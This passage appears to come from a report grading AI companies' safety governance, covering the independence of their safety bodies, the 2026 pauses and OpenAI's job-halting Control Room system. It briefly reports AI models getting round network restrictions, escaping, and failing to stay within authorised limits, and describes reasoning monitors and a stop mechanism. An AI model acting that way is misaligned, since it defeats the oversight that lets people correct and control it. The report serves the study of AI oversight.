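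Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 leaves decisions about risk with the company's leaders. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, controls most of the shareholder votes, so even a determined board could not easily overrule him. xAI's risk management framework of August 2025 provides for staff who "own" particular risks, but does not specify who appoints them or whether they can stop anything. xAI became part of SpaceX in February 2026, which added another layer of management between those staff and Elon Musk.

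The table does not include DeepSeek, a well-known Chinese developer, because it had not published a safety framework by the end of 2025. The seven tests require at least a named body and a description of its powers.

### The companies against the seven tests

"Not disclosed" means the documents discussed here do not contain the answer. In the last row, a company is rated "partial" if someone outside management can overrule executives on safety, "weak" if it has named safety bodies that management leads, and "not shown" if its documents mention no such body.

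| Test | OpenAI (April 2025 to November 2026) | Anthropic (October 2024 to February 2026) | Google DeepMind (April to September 2025) | Meta (February 2025) | xAI (August 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Appointment and removal | Chief executive or delegate appoints the advisory group; committee members come from the Foundation's board | Rules for removing the officer not disclosed | Executives lead the councils; removal not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
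| 2. Pay and shares | Not disclosed | Officer is a co-founder with a large stake; trustees own no shares | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| 3. Budget | Leadership funds safety work; company must resource the Foundation, amount not disclosed | Officer oversees resources; budget not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| 4. Access without asking | Committee may require reports; direct access to records not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
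| 5. Holds and stops | Advisory group cannot stop work; committee can halt releases; power over internal tests not disclosed | Officer shared the final decision with the chief executive; power to act alone not disclosed | Veto not disclosed | Company leaders decide | Not disclosed |
| 6. Board and regulator | Committee is part of the Foundation's board; OpenAI's leaders meet the attorneys general | Officer reports serious violations to the board; route to a regulator not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
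| 7. Dissent | Advisory group's reasons recorded internally; right to publish not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Rating | Partial | Partial | Weak | Not shown | Not shown |

The most important difference is whether anyone outside management can block its decisions. OpenAI's committee can, at least for releases, and directors chosen by Anthropic's trust could by outvoting or replacing the chief executive. OpenAI's arrangement is faster and more specific, but Anthropic's has fewer conflicts of interest at the top, because the trustees own no shares while most members of OpenAI's committee also serve the company. Neither arrangement clearly covers an internal test that goes wrong overnight.

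The companies also differ in how much authority they give the people closest to the models. An Anthropic officer who shared the final decision could refuse to agree to it, whereas OpenAI's advisory group can be overruled even when it is right. This makes OpenAI more dependent on its board committee, which sees less, meets less often and apparently has no staff.

No company disclosed enough to pass the test on access, but this gap may be the easiest to fix. A developer could publish a one-page list of the systems that its safety committee or officer can search without asking permission, and the list would not reveal any model designs.

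### What the AI Safety Index measures

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI, publishes the AI Safety Index, which grades AI companies. The December 2025 edition gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ overall and Google DeepMind a C. Meta, xAI and three Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, received grades in the D range. Anthropic ranked first both overall and on governance.

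The institute's staff collect evidence on each company from public documents and a voluntary company questionnaire. A panel of outside experts then awards letter grades in six areas. One of these, governance and accountability, includes a company's legal structure and whistleblowing policy.

This method is good at identifying companies that disclose little, and its ranking broadly agrees with the table above. But a company can raise its grade by publishing a policy that it later ignores, and the questionnaire records only what the company's own staff are willing to write down. The panel couldn't see whether an objection had ever stopped anything, so a C+ in this index should be read as a grade for what a company has disclosed and promised. The December 2025 grades also came before Anthropic changed its scaling policy and before the July incident, so they are a poor guide to where either company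 stands now.

### What the pauses of 2026 show

Conduct can reveal authority that documents leave vague. Both OpenAI and Anthropic made expensive decisions in the second half of 2026.

On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI kept a significant number of Astra workloads paused until they met a higher security standard. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that the company's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead. After a research model got round network restrictions on September 20, OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had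 not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

Anthropic stopped outside hacking evaluations in August and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. This was six months after it dropped its promise to pause, which suggests that the company will still sometimes stop when no rule requires it to.

Other decisions went the opposite way. In March 2026 OpenAI published an account of how it monitored its internal coding agents, but it later admitted that its monitors for the models' reasoning "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". The *Preparedness Framework* said OpenAI expected to update the document before any model reached the Critical level. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had reached that level in cybersecurity, and the April 2025 text was still in place. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had promised a revision.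 The company did apply extra safeguards to Astra, but it chose them for a particular model it wanted to release, whereas a framework is meant to set them beforehand.

Astra's design may also make the model harder to monitor. Korbak and colleagues wrote that Korbak had investigated the cause of a drop in people's ability to monitor the reasoning of "Astra-class models". They also quoted OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that this ability was "trending in a negative direction". Nothing published shows whether anyone asked the Safety Advisory Group about the design, or whether the group objected to it.

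The pauses are good evidence that OpenAI's and Anthropic's leaders will sometimes accept delays for safety, but much weaker evidence that a safety team could have forced those delays. Suppose a safety team wants to stop ten training runs, and executives agree about nine. The public would see ten pauses if the team could stop a run itself, and nine if only the executives could. Outsiders couldn't tell from the number of announcements who had the power. Only the run that the team and the executives disagreed about would show that, and it is the one a company is least likely to publicise.

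Commercial interest and safety also overlapped more than usual in 2026. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, several states were investigating it, and 394 of its employees had signed a petition for slower development. A second escape by a newly released model could have cost the company more than delaying a release. Executives may well have acted on principle, but a chief executive who cared only about the share price could have made the same decisions.

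The best evidence of independent authority at OpenAI is Kolter's testimony in May 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. He said that the Safety and Security Committee had twice formally requested delays to models, and had delayed others by asking for more information before its final review. In these cases, a body outside management started the process. Kolter also said that there had been no pushback, which could mean that executives respect the committee or that it has asked only for delays they could easily accept. The dates, models and reasons have not been disclosed.

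OpenAI has since built a tool that would make such authority easier to use. OpenAI's *Control Room*, from November 2026, describes a central system that tracks research jobs and can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Raj (2026) reports in *Stopped in 35 secs* that each job gets an identification number, and the software that runs the model keeps checking whether that job still has permission to continue. When a monitoring system triggers a stop, Control Room refuses all further requests from the job. If Control Room fails, every request is refused. OpenAI is trying to remove the delay of up to 35 seconds, which comes from a cache that handles the volume of requests.

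This is a large improvement on July, when stopping the tests took hours. It also removes a common objection to giving a safety body the power to stop work, which is that stops are slow and messy. Agentic research jobs must now have an approved safety case, a written argument that the work is safe enough to run. But neither account names who approves the safety case, or who besides the monitoring software may order a stop. If only research managers can do either, the company can stop work faster, but the same people still control the decision. Giving the Safety and Security Committee's staff their own credentials for the system would greatly increase their authority with only a small technical change.

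### The case for integrated safety teams

Developers have a serious argument for keeping safety staff close to research. When OpenAI reorganised its research, safety and policy teams in 2024, it said it wanted them to work more closely together. Researchers who work on training every day can spot a bad incentive while it is still easy to fix. A separate team may see the model only near its release date, when the team can do little except object. Isolation can also make a team easy to ignore. OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team even though it had a separate identity and a promised share of computing power.

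An executive who runs both research and safety can also move people and computing power from one to the other without negotiating with a rival department. If that person takes safety seriously, the company may act faster than one with a formally independent team. OpenAI can cite its autumn pauses as examples, and Anthropic can make a similar argument about Kaplan.

This is a good case for integrating the people who build safeguards, but not those who investigate why a safeguard failed, because they could be judging their own work. Integration also did not stop OpenAI's early warnings from getting lost between teams. A developer can leave its safety researchers where they are and still put a small evidence unit outside the researchers' chain of command. This would preserve most of the collaboration the companies want to protect.

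### What would change the ratings

Each rating depends on evidence that a company could publish or that a court could bring out.

- OpenAI would move up if it published the committee's contract and the resolution behind it, showed that they cover internal tests, and named staff who work only for the committee. Its annual mission report is the obvious place to do this. The promised rewrite of the *Preparedness Framework* could help too, if a formal objection from the Safety Advisory Group blocked a decision until the committee had ruled on it. OpenAI would move down if its share sale weakened the Foundation's rights, or if the lawsuits revealed that executives had kept the June warnings from the committee.
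- Anthropic would move up if it appointed a Responsible Scaling Officer with no research post and no shares, and required a vote of the trust's directors to remove that person. A documented case in which the officer stopped work over the chief executive's objection would count for even more. It would move down if shareholders used their power to change the trust, or if Anthropic went ahead with a model after the officer had found its safeguards inadequate.
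- Google DeepMind would move up if a council could refer a disputed launch to Alphabet's independent directors. Evidence that a council had blocked a launch Google's management wanted would also improve its rating, even without a change in the rules.
- Meta and xAI could leave "not shown" by naming a responsible person or committee and publishing who appoints it. To reach "partial", they would have to give someone power over a chief executive who controls the company, and Zuckerberg and Musk would each have to agree to that.
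- DeepSeek would become ratable once it published a framework that named a safety body and described its powers. A rating above "weak" would also need evidence about how that body deals with the Chinese authorities, because a team can be independent of its managers and still have no say over what officials require.
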